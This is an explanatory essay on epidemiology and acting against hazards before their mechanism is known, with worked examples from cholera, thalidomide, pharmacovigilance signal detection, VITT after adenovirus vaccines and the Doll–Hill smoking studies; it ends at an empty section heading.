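# Acting on Hazards Before Their Mechanism Is Known: Medicine, Public Health and AI Risk

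## Association, cause and mechanism

Epidemiologists, who study the distribution and causes of disease, have often had to act against a hazard before anyone could explain how it caused harm. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared households by their water company. Cholera killed 71 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, whose water was grossly polluted, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by the rival Lambeth Company, whose water was free of sewage. Snow could not identify the microbe responsible, and Robert Koch did not isolate the cholera bacterium for another thirty years. In *The Environment and Disease*, the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) wrote that this wait hardly weakened Snow's case, though it made the case harder to defend against critics.

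People now appeal to this history when they argue about artificial intelligence. Some warn that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Some sceptics ask for a concrete mechanism, meaning the steps by which the catastrophe would come about, before anyone acts on the warning. Others answer that doctors did not wait for one. Judging that answer requires knowing what doctors did and did not know when they acted, which takes a few terms to describe.

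### An invented factory

In a hypothetical factory with 2,000 workers, half handle a solvent. Investigators follow all the workers for ten years and count how many develop a chronic lung disease.

| | Lung disease | No lung disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled the solvent | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |
| Did not handle it | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

The disease struck 4.2% of the solvent handlers and 1.4% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk of 3. A relative risk of 1 would mean that both groups had the same rate. If the solvent made no difference and the 56 cases fell at random between two equal groups, a split as lopsided as 42 to 14 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The solvent and the disease are therefore associated in this factory, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would explain.

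A relative risk does not show how common a disease is. The Oregon State University textbook chapter *Introduction to 2 x 2 Tables, Epidemiologic Study Design* describes a disease that affects two in a million unexposed people and one in a million exposed people over twenty years. The exposure halves the risk, giving a relative risk of 0.5, but spares only one person in a million. In the factory the difference is larger, with 28 extra cases among 1,000 handlers.

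The investigators ran a cohort study, in which they sorted healthy people by exposure, followed them and counted who fell ill. A major strength of this design is that the exposure comes before the disease. But it is slow, and follow-up can take decades for a cancer that appears late in life.

A case-control study instead starts with people who already have the disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), and compares their past exposures. In the factory, investigators might interview all 56 patients and one healthy worker in ten, which would give them about 96 controls who had handled the solvent and 99 who had not. From this sample they can calculate an odds ratio but not a relative risk, because the percentage of solvent handlers who are ill (42 of 138, or 30%) depends on how many healthy people they chose to interview. The odds of having handled the solvent are 42 to 14, or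 3, among the patients and 96 to 99, or 0.97, among the controls. Dividing 3 by 0.97 gives an odds ratio of 3.09, very close to the relative risk that the cohort study found after ten years.

The two numbers agree because the disease is rare. An Oregon State University chapter puts the limit for this at a prevalence of about 5%, above which the numbers diverge. In the chapter's ten-person example, three of four smokers and two of six non-smokers have high blood pressure, so the relative risk is about 2.3 and the odds ratio is 6. The *Glossary* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses "relative risk" as a general name that also covers the odds ratio, so anyone who reads of "a relative risk of 6" has to check which ratio the writer meant.

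The results of case-control studies also depend heavily on who the controls are. Hill borrows an example from J. A. Heady, in which investigators ask patients awaiting surgery for a peptic ulcer about recent domestic crises, and use patients awaiting surgery for a hernia as controls. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may well stay at home for a while with a hernia. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way would reproduce the error.

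### What makes it a cause

Hill set aside the philosophy of causation and asked the practical question of whether changing A would change how often B happens. CDC's definition is similar, in that reducing a cause in a population should reduce the disease. Modern epidemiologists tend to define causation by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) defines the true causal effect as the difference between a person's outcome after the exposure and the outcome the same person would have had without it, all else being equal. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so investigators compare groups instead, and the comparison becomes less reliable the more the groups differ in other respects.

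The two groups in the factory may differ in more than whether they handle the solvent. Suppose that 800 of the solvent handlers work in an old, dusty building, but only 100 of the other workers do. Suppose also that 5% of the people in that building develop the lung disease, whatever they handle, compared with 1% of the people elsewhere. The handlers then have 40 cases from the old building and 2 from the rest of the site, for a total of 42. The other workers have 5 and 9, for a total of 14. These totals match the table even though the solvent has no effect, so replacing it would still leave 42 sick workers among the handlers.

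The old building is a confounder, a third factor that is linked to both the exposure and the outcome and can create or distort an association between them. Shimonovich and colleagues use a deliberately simplified example in which overcrowded housing leads to both heavier drinking and active tuberculosis. Drinking and tuberculosis would then be associated in the data even if alcohol had no effect on the disease.

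The remedy is to compare handlers with non-handlers inside the building. The investigators find 5% in both groups, and the association disappears. This is easy, but only if somebody has thought of the building and recorded who worked where. A test of statistical significance doesn't help, because it addresses only chance, and chance was not the problem here. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that researchers still mistake statistical precision for validity in this way. As aids to judgement, Hill offered nine viewpoints from which to examine an association, and he refused to make any of them a strict requirement.

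A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. If alcohol leads to active tuberculosis, one proposed mechanism is that drinking weakens the immune system, which lets a dormant infection break out. The weakened immune system is a step between drinking and disease, whereas the overcrowded housing contributes to both. People may know some links in a mechanism and only guess at others, and Hill thought a few links might be enough, depending on the circumstances.

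None of the definitions of cause above includes these steps. By Hill's test, the solvent is a cause if removing it would reduce the number of cases, even if nobody can describe what it does to a lung. So it is coherent to say that A causes B and that nobody knows how. Philosophers of medicine disagree, however, about whether investigators can in practice be confident that A causes B without some understanding of how it does so.

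### Whether, which and how

When people say that a danger is "not understood", they may mean any of three things.

People who say that a hazard's mechanism is unknown may mean that nobody knows whether the suspected hazard causes the harm. For example, a doctor reports that a patient's liver failed two weeks after the patient started a new drug. The cause could be the drug, the illness it was meant to treat, or something else.

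They may mean that A plainly does harm but nobody knows which agent in A is responsible. In an unexplained outbreak, investigators may trace every patient to one banquet before a laboratory finds the germ or the poison. Hill gives the example of a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer and eleven of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national death rates, one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from nasal sinus cancer would have been expected. Deaths from other causes were about normal, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had changed some of its methods in 1923, long before anyone recognised a hazard, and men who joined after that year had no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer. When Hill described the case, nobody had identified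 the substance responsible, but he doubted that anyone in his audience would hesitate to call the evidence proof of a grave industrial hazard.

Or they may mean that nobody knows how A does its harm. In 1964, when a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer, nobody could trace the steps from inhaling smoke to developing a tumour. Smoking is an imperfect example, since it was also unclear which of the many substances in smoke mattered most. Arsenic is a clearer example, because Hill had no doubt that it causes skin cancer in people, although nobody had managed to produce the effect experimentally in any other animal.

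These gaps in knowledge have different consequences. If the factory's managers do not know whether the solvent is harmful, they may replace it needlessly while the dust keeps making people ill. If a refinery's managers know that a process kills but not which substance in it does, they can still protect the workers, but only by a broad measure such as shutting the process down or rebuilding it. Not knowing how the harm happens hinders prevention least, since a smoker can stop smoking without knowing any biochemistry, but it hinders prediction much more. Without a known mechanism, it is hard to predict whether a filter will make a cigarette safer, or whether a dose far below any studied is harmful.

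Not knowing how a hazard causes harm is easy to confuse with not knowing whether it does. A manufacturer can point out that nobody knows how its product would cause a disease, and leave the public thinking that nobody knows whether it does. A campaigner can make the opposite mistake by citing smoking to justify action against a new hazard. The 1964 committee had 36 studies that tied smoking to lung cancer, while the new hazard may have none. The smoking precedent shows that people can act without knowing the mechanism, but it gives much less support for acting before they know whether the hazard causes harm.

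### Believing and acting

Hill also distinguished evidence good enough to believe a causal claim from evidence good enough to act on it. He held that science should judge evidence on its merits, whatever the consequences, but he expected people in practice to apply "differential standards before we convict". He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, and replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workshop on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up their cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked, though he did not require that every critic be answered.

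Phillips and Goodman draw two rules from this passage. Believing that something is a cause does not by itself justify action, and being uncertain whether it is a cause does not by itself rule action out. Suppose the investigators at the factory put the chance that the solvent is harmful at 50%. If another solvent works just as well, costs the same and is known to be safe, the managers should switch right away. If the current solvent is the only way to make a medicine that thousands of patients depend on, they would do better to improve the ventilation and find out more, even though the evidence and the degree of belief are the same. Someone could also be certain that an exposure doubles the risk of a disease and still reasonably leave it alone, if the risk rises only from one in a million to two in a million.

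Hill thought the relative risk was far more informative than the absolute difference about whether an exposure is a cause. But he said one must use the difference to know how many extra deaths the exposure brings, which is the figure needed for a decision.

Phillips and Goodman point out that Hill, in his morning-sickness example, assumed without support that restricting the drug would do no great harm if the suspicion proved wrong. They note the irony that Bendectin, a popular morning-sickness drug, was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated. How much harm a precaution does is a factual question, and people who call the harm small should have checked. Some precautions clearly do little harm. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives the example of an unimportant food additive, which a regulator may ban on weak evidence without first deciding whether it causes harm.

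Waiting also carries risks. Phillips and Goodman observe that keeping things as they are is itself a decision, which regulators often make because nobody has yet "proven" an association, even when there is enough evidence to strongly suspect a cause. Knowing the mechanism can help with such a decision by making the causal claim more or less probable and by showing which measure would work. The more the other evidence has already settled these two points, the less a decision-maker loses by not knowing the mechanism.

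## Detecting a drug safety signal

Companies test new drugs on volunteers before selling them, but these trials miss many harms. According to *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*, a 2022 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, trials involve too few people, end too soon and leave out vulnerable groups such as the elderly. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. Even if one occurred, the doctors running the trial might reasonably attribute it to something else, since livers also fail without the drug. The harm then comes to light only after the drug goes on sale, and only if somebody links the liver failures to it.

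### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping pill. Its researchers had made the compound while looking for an antibiotic (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018, *Unlocking a dark past*). It showed no antibiotic activity, but it put about 60% of patients to sleep. It did not put mice and rats to sleep, and they tolerated very high doses. Thalidomide also relieved nausea, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness.

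Reports of severe birth defects soon appeared, but at first they met with denials that thalidomide was responsible. In 1961 the doctors William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany independently identified the drug as the cause. Grünenthal stopped selling it in Germany that year, but some women elsewhere were still taking it in 1962. Doctors reported over 10,000 affected children from more than 46 countries, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*.

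Neither doctor could explain how the drug caused the harm. They had noticed an unusual pattern of malformations, often shortened or missing limbs, in children whose mothers had taken it. Later researchers proposed several mechanisms, for example that thalidomide stops new blood vessels from growing. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, note that these theories rarely explained the full range of defects.

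In 2010 Takumi Ito and colleagues found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, which belongs to a group of proteins that tag other proteins in the cell for destruction. Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa (2020), in *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, explain that the drug changes which proteins get the tag. To find which lost protein mattered to an embryo, Donovan and colleagues treated human embryonic stem cells for five hours with thalidomide or one of two close chemical relatives. They reasoned that all three drugs would have to destroy the responsible protein. Of about 10,000 proteins they measured, only SALL4 fell sharply with all three. When they removed cereblon from cells, the drugs no longer affected SALL4.

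The protein SALL4 controls other genes during development. People born with one faulty copy of its gene may have missing thumbs, malformed ears and eyes, and heart defects. These defects look so much like those caused by thalidomide that doctors have misdiagnosed some of these people as thalidomide cases. Nobody can test whether thalidomide acts through SALL4 in human embryos in the womb, so the theory rests on cell experiments and this resemblance.

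The theory also explains why thalidomide doesn't cause the typical defects in rodents. Donovan and colleagues found that the drug triggers the destruction of SALL4 in humans, other primates and rabbits, but not in rodents. *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* reports that mouse and rat cereblon differs from the human version at two points in the region where the drug binds. According to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*, mice have received doses of 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight without developing the typical defects, while 0.5 mg per kilogram is enough to cause them in people. That paper, published in 2021, still described a full understanding of the mechanism as an urgent challenge.

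In 1961, the doctors' observations were right despite misleading evidence from mice and rats. Anyone who had insisted on a mechanism before withdrawing the drug would have waited 49 years for cereblon and 57 for SALL4. Knowing the mechanism is still useful, because doctors now prescribe thalidomide for a complication of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and chemists who want a safer relative of the drug know which protein to check.

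### Spontaneous reports and the proportional reporting ratio

Anyone who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can now report it to a central database, such as the UK's Yellow Card scheme or the Adverse Event Reporting System of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This system, called spontaneous reporting, means that regulators no longer rely on alert doctors writing to journals. Reports to the FDA's system rose from 780,000 in 2011 to more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. That is too many for anyone to find a pattern by reading them one at a time.

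The regulators are looking for a signal, which is information that suggests a product may cause a harm and is strong enough to justify checking. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a signal from a purely numerical result. A database search may show that reports of a drug mention some event unusually often, but this finding becomes a signal in the full sense only when somebody has judged a causal link likely enough to investigate.

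Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple search of this kind on the Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. The search sorts every report in the database into four groups.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

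The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of all the other reports:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

If an event makes up 4% of the reports on a drug and 1% of the reports on other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4.

A common screening rule flags a drug and an event if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4 and at least 3 reports include both. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. In a single comparison, chance produces a value of 4 or more a little under 5% of the time. Here one would expect about 5 reports of the event among the drug's 500, and there are 20, which gives a chi-squared of about 42, so the pair easily passes. A newer drug with 2 reports of the event out of 50 would also have a PRR of 4, but it would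 fail because its chi-squared would be about 2 and it would have too few reports of the event.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) includes the PRR in the system for analysing its own database. A study in the EMA catalogue used another rule, which also requires three reports but replaces the other two conditions with the requirement that the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval be above 1. The interval in the example meets this requirement, running from about 2.6 to 6.2. Lowering a threshold raises more false alarms, while raising it misses more real harms.

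When Evans and colleagues applied their method to reports from 1996 to 1998, it flagged 481 pairs. Of these, 70% were adverse reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating. Evans and colleagues recommended the remaining 17%, about 82 pairs, for further evaluation. The known reactions show that the method can find real harms, but also that little of what it finds is new.

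Reviewers then use clinical judgement. They check whether the product's official information already lists the reaction, and they read the individual reports to find out whether the event came after the drug, what other illnesses the patient had and what tests the doctors ran. For a rare condition that drugs usually cause, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a few well-documented cases can be persuasive.

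### Why the ratio is not a risk

The PRR resembles the relative risk from a cohort study, but it compares proportions of reports rather than proportions of people. The investigators in the solvent factory knew that 1,000 people had handled the solvent, whereas nobody can tell from a reporting database how many people took the drug. The 20 reports in the example would represent one case in 500 users if 10,000 people took it, but one in 100,000 if two million did. The PRR is 4 either way. The true number of cases is probably higher than 20, since doctors report only some of the reactions they see.

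Doctors also choose which reactions to report, and those choices alone can change the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose doctors stop reporting headaches from the drug, and its total falls from 500 reports to 250. The 20 serious reports now make up 8% of the total and the PRR doubles from 4 to 8, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

The PRR also depends on reports about other drugs. If another drug well known for the same event adds 3,000 reports of it, the event's share of reports on the other drugs rises to 3.9%, the PRR falls to about 1.03, and the pair no longer passes the screen. Pharmacologists call this masking. Cutroneo and colleagues warn for this reason against taking the lack of a statistical flag as evidence that a drug is safe.

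Publicity can increase the number of reports. After a manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle breakdown increased for other drugs in the same class. The disease being treated can also confound the reports. Diabetes itself raises the risk of an inflamed pancreas, so there will be reports of the condition in people taking diabetes drugs whether or not the drugs contribute to it.

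Several research teams have compared reporting ratios with relative risks from proper studies of the same reactions and found only weak to moderate correlations. Researchers still often present the ratios as risks. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly chosen papers of this kind, many of which overstated the causal link or based clinical advice on it.

Reporting systems also do badly at detecting increases in events that are common anyway. If a drug slightly raised the number of heart attacks, few doctors would suspect it, because many of their patients have heart attacks without it. Health records are better suited to this, since they cover patients who took the drug and stayed well. But Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues (2016), in *A Supervised Adverse Drug Reaction Signalling Framework Imitating Bradford Hill's Causality Considerations*, point out that automated searches of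 such records had produced many false positives. Their own program, trained on features modelled on five of Hill's viewpoints, did better, but they tested it on drugs and reactions for which the answer was already known.

All of these methods can shorten the time between the first injuries and the first suspicion, but none can detect a hazard before somebody is harmed.

### What becomes of signals

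A 2007 US law requires the FDA to publish potential safety signals every quarter. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., BMJ, 2022) tracks the 603 signals reported between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to action. Most of the action was mild. The FDA changed the drug's label for 319 signals and issued a public communication for 59. US rules allow a warning before causation is established, so a label change does not mean the FDA had concluded that the drug was the cause.

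To see whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions, the team searched the literature on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% were case reports or collections of them. The FDA had resolved 76 of the signals, and 57 of those had relevant published research. At least one study supported the FDA's action on 17 of the 57. Sentinel, the FDA's programme for searching insurance claims and health records, had published assessments relevant to four of the signals, and none of those assessments supported the agency's action.

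Dhodapkar and colleagues concluded that either the FDA acts on evidence it does not publish or it should evaluate signals more thoroughly. The other actions were not necessarily mistakes, since a published study can easily be too small to detect a rare harm. But an outsider cannot tell from the public record how many of the signals were real.

Withdrawing a drug is a much bigger step than changing its label. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, World Health Organization lists, reference books and journals for medicines withdrawn because of suspected harm. Nearly all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013. For each product, the researchers recorded the strongest kind of evidence available before the year it was first withdrawn.

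| Strongest evidence before withdrawal | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised studies | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from a mechanism | 56 | 12.1% |

Case reports have become less dominant as evidence for withdrawing drugs. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 products.

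The table lists only the strongest evidence for each product, and reasoning from a mechanism ranked lowest. Somebody may well have understood the mechanism of a drug in the case-report row, so the table does not show that regulators ignored mechanisms. Regulators and companies have acted on case reports far more often, but for about one withdrawn drug in eight, the best evidence was an account of how the drug might do harm, without strong evidence of harm in patients.

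The figures also do not show that case reports are reliable, because the sample contains only withdrawn drugs. It leaves out drugs that attracted alarming reports but stayed on sale and turned out to be harmless.

Half of the products were not withdrawn in any country until at least six years after the first published report of the reaction, and a quarter not until at least 15 years after it. For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay was three years. Among these newer drugs, the delay did not shorten consistently over time, and a quicker first report was not associated with a quicker withdrawal. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that 179 of the 462 products were withdrawn in only one country, while 43 were withdrawn worldwide. Some of the 179 may never have been sold elsewhere. For the rest, regulators in different countries responded differently to the same suspicion.

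### Clots after adenovirus-vector vaccines

Regulators reacted within weeks to a safety signal that emerged in early 2021. Two COVID-19 vaccines, from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, used a modified adenovirus (a common kind of virus that often causes colds) to carry genetic instructions into cells. A few recipients, often young and previously healthy, developed dangerous clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, along with very low counts of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. *Vaccine-Associated Autoimmunity* credits research groups in Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom with describing such cases.

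Several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. On 13 April the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, after six cases of clots in the brain's veins among about 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

Six cases in 6.8 million doses is fewer than one in a million, and most drugs could cause harm at that rate without anyone noticing. Several things made this signal easier to see. Clots together with a low platelet count are an unusual combination, so doctors were less likely to attribute the cases to chance. The illness also began within a fairly narrow period, 5 to 30 days after the injection, and health authorities knew how many doses they had given. Reports generally cannot be used to calculate rates, but Cutroneo and colleagues make an exception for vaccines when the background rate of the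 illness is known.

Researchers identified part of the mechanism in 2021. The patients had antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies and the protein form clumps that activate more platelets, which causes clots and uses up platelets. Doctors already knew of a similar reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The finding gave doctors a laboratory test for the new disorder but did not explain why a vaccine would provoke such antibodies. In 2025, *Anti-Platelet factor 4 immunothrombosis* still described the original trigger as unidentified.

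Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, have since proposed the missing steps. VITT is vaccine-induced, or virus-induced, immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis. In their account, a person first catches an ordinary adenovirus and makes antibodies against protein VII, which lies inside the virus. The vaccine contains the same protein and boosts the response. As the antibody-producing cells multiply, one acquires a mutation that replaces a single positively charged building block of the antibody with a negatively charged one. The altered antibody binds strongly to platelet factor 4, which is positively charged and resembles part of protein VII.

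The team had several kinds of evidence for this. They found the mutation in the antibodies of all 21 patients whose antibodies they sequenced. Clots developed in 13 of 15 mice given an antibody copied from a patient's, but in only 3 of 12 given the same antibody with the mutation reversed. Of 100 patients, 99 had inherited one of two nearly identical versions of an antibody gene, which only 20 to 60% of people carry, depending on ethnicity. The need for both the gene version and the mutation would help explain why the disorder is so rare.

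Parts of the causal chain remain uncertain. The mice received ready-made antibodies, so the experiment does not show that a vaccine can start the process. Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out other contributing factors. A September 2026 review, *Spike Protein at the Crossroads of Long-COVID and Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, describes the trigger as not fully understood.

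A case unrelated to vaccination supports the role of the virus. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who developed the disorder about a week after the first symptoms of a respiratory infection. His antibodies had the same mutation, and the doctors identified the adenovirus that had infected him. The critical stretch of the virus's protein VII is 15 amino acids long and differs only slightly from the same stretch in the two vaccines. Irsara and colleagues do not yet know which of the 15 matter.

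Regulators paused a vaccine in 2021 without knowing the mechanism, but vaccine designers need to know it because they would like to keep using adenovirus vaccines, which are cheap and quick to produce. With case reports alone, the only sure way to prevent the clots is to use a different kind of vaccine. If Wang and colleagues are right, replacing protein VII with a version that does not provoke these antibodies could make adenovirus vaccines safer.

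## Ruling out other explanations: smoking and lung cancer

England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought the increase was mostly due to better diagnosis. The statistician Percy Stocks pointed out that deaths had risen just as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, which better diagnosis would not explain. The two main remaining explanations were polluted air and tobacco.

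A few small studies already pointed to tobacco. In Germany in 1939, F. H. Müller found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men of the same ages. In Britain, Ernest Kennaway's study of death certificates also suggested a connection with cigarettes. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British response, Kennaway's work had little influence because few people at the time accepted a statistical correlation as an explanation.

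### The London hospital study

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported the first large British study. Richard Doll was a physician, and Hill was the statistician who later proposed the nine viewpoints. They asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of patients with lung, stomach, colon or rectal cancer. Four almoners (hospital social workers) then interviewed the patients about their smoking. For each patient with lung cancer, the almoners also interviewed a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, in the same hospital at about the same time. This produced 709 pairs, 649 of men and 60 of women.

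Nearly all the men smoked, so the main comparison depends on the few who did not. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 controls, an odds ratio of about 14. Among the women, 19 of the 60 patients and 32 of the 60 controls were non-smokers, an odds ratio of about 2.5.

Chance is a poor explanation for the men's result. If smoking had nothing to do with lung cancer, each of the 29 non-smokers would be as likely to be among the patients as among the controls. Only two were patients, and a fair coin tossed 29 times gives two heads or fewer about once in 1.2 million tries. The evidence on women was weaker, since chance would produce a difference that large between one and two times in a hundred.

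Doll and Hill also compared how much the men had smoked before they fell ill, counting pipe tobacco as the equivalent number of cigarettes.

| Cigarettes a day | Men with lung cancer | Control men | Patients per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 0.07 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 0.60 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 0.85 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 1.03 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 1.92 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 2.46 |

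The last column rises at every step, whereas it would stay close to 1 if smoking made no difference. The first row contains only two patients, so the exact size of the jump from 0.07 to 0.60 is unreliable. But the rise continues among the smokers, where there are more patients. This matters because non-smokers were unusual men in 1950 and may have differed from smokers in many ways, whereas a man who smoked 30 cigarettes a day probably had more in common with a man who smoked 10.

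Doll and Hill used the controls who lived in Greater London to estimate how many Londoners smoked each amount, then calculated rough relative risks for people aged 45 to 74. Relative to a risk of 1 for non-smokers, the risk was 6 at three cigarettes a day, 19 at ten, 26 at twenty, 49 at thirty-five and 65 at sixty. They called the assumptions behind these figures speculative.

### Checking for bias

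Doll and Hill spent most of their effort looking for bias. The almoners who interviewed patients might have questioned those with lung cancer more closely about smoking. Doll and Hill had hoped to keep the almoners from knowing which cancer a patient had, but this proved impractical, and the almoners knew the site of the cancer for all but 61 of the 1,732 cancer patients.

The almoners had interviewed 209 people who they believed had lung cancer but who turned out not to have it. If the almoners had been exaggerating the smoking of people they thought had the disease, these people would have looked like heavy smokers too. Sixteen of them smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, fewer than the roughly 21 expected if they had smoked like the other patients without lung cancer.

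Patients with chest disease might also have exaggerated how much they smoked because they blamed smoking for their illness. But 335 patients with respiratory diseases other than lung cancer gave much the same smoking histories as patients with healthy lungs. Errors of memory were less of a concern. When the interviewers questioned 50 control patients again at least six months later, some answers changed, but Doll and Hill judged the histories accurate enough to show broad differences between groups.

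The controls might have smoked less than the general public. To check this, Doll and Hill divided all the patients without lung cancer into five groups by disease, and found no significant difference in smoking between them. The controls would therefore have misled only if patients with every kind of disease smoked less than the public. Any bias probably made the difference between lung cancer patients and controls look smaller than it was. Smoking also causes heart attacks and emphysema (Jha, 2020, *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*), so some of the controls were probably in hospital because they smoked.

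The one real difference that remained was where the patients lived. More of the lung cancer patients than of the controls lived outside London, because they had come to the capital for specialist treatment. But people in the country smoked less than Londoners, so this could not explain why the lung cancer patients smoked more. They also smoked more among 98 pairs from ordinary district hospitals, where all the patients were Londoners.

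Polluted air was harder to rule out, but it did not fit the difference between the sexes. Men and women breathe much the same air, yet in 1936–39 lung cancer killed 10.6 per 100,000 men and 2.5 per 100,000 women. Most women at the ages when people get cancer had never smoked or had only recently started. Doll and Hill calculated that if non-smokers of both sexes faced the same risk, the 16 non-smokers with lung cancer in Greater London should have been one man and 15 women, and all 16 were women. So few cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with smoking accounting for the difference.

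None of these checks required knowing what smoke does to a lung. Doll and Hill wrote that they had no evidence about which substance was responsible. Researchers had found only one known carcinogen in tobacco smoke, arsenic, which might have come from insecticides sprayed on the crop. If so, the tobacco itself might not have been dangerous.

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer. They rejected the idea that the disease made people smoke, since the patients had taken up the habit before they had symptoms. Their argument was weakest on the possibility that a common cause led to both smoking and the disease, where they said only that they could not think of one.

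### The American studies and the British doctors

Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar American study in the same year. Of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar ages. In the cancer group, 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the others. *Can yesterday's smoking research inform today's shiftwork research?* (Erren and Lewis, 2017) quotes Wynder's later remark that the relative risks were so large that his paper with Graham contained no statistical test.

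*The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954) lists a dozen papers that compared the smoking of people with and without lung cancer, all with consistent results. But a method can have the same flaw every time somebody uses it, as in Heady's example of the ulcer and hernia patients, so a different kind of study would be more convincing than another of the same kind.

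In 1951 the British Medical Association sent a questionnaire about smoking to every doctor in the country. The resulting cohort study included 40,701 doctors, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control* (Toporcov and Wünsch Filho, 2018). Doll and Hill then recorded which doctors died and of what causes. The doctors had described their smoking before they fell ill, so a diagnosis of cancer could not influence their answers. Doll and Hill also did not have to choose hospital controls.

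The first results, in 1954, confirmed that smokers were much more likely to die of lung cancer. In his 1965 lecture, Hill reported that such studies had found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at twenty to thirty times the rate. The 1950 study's rough estimate of about 50 times for people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day was therefore probably too high, but the risk still rose with the amount smoked.

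American researchers ran large cohort studies as well, including one that Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn led for the American Cancer Society. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) re-examined the evidence available to the committee that advised the US Surgeon General in 1964. All 24 case-control studies of lung cancer and all seven cohort studies found more of the disease among smokers. The committee's simple pooling of the cohort studies gave a relative risk of 10.8, and the individual studies ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. Parascandola and colleagues pooled the case-control studies themselves and got an odds ratio of 5.43. This estimate may be lower partly because some hospital controls were ill from smoking.

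### Fisher and Berkson

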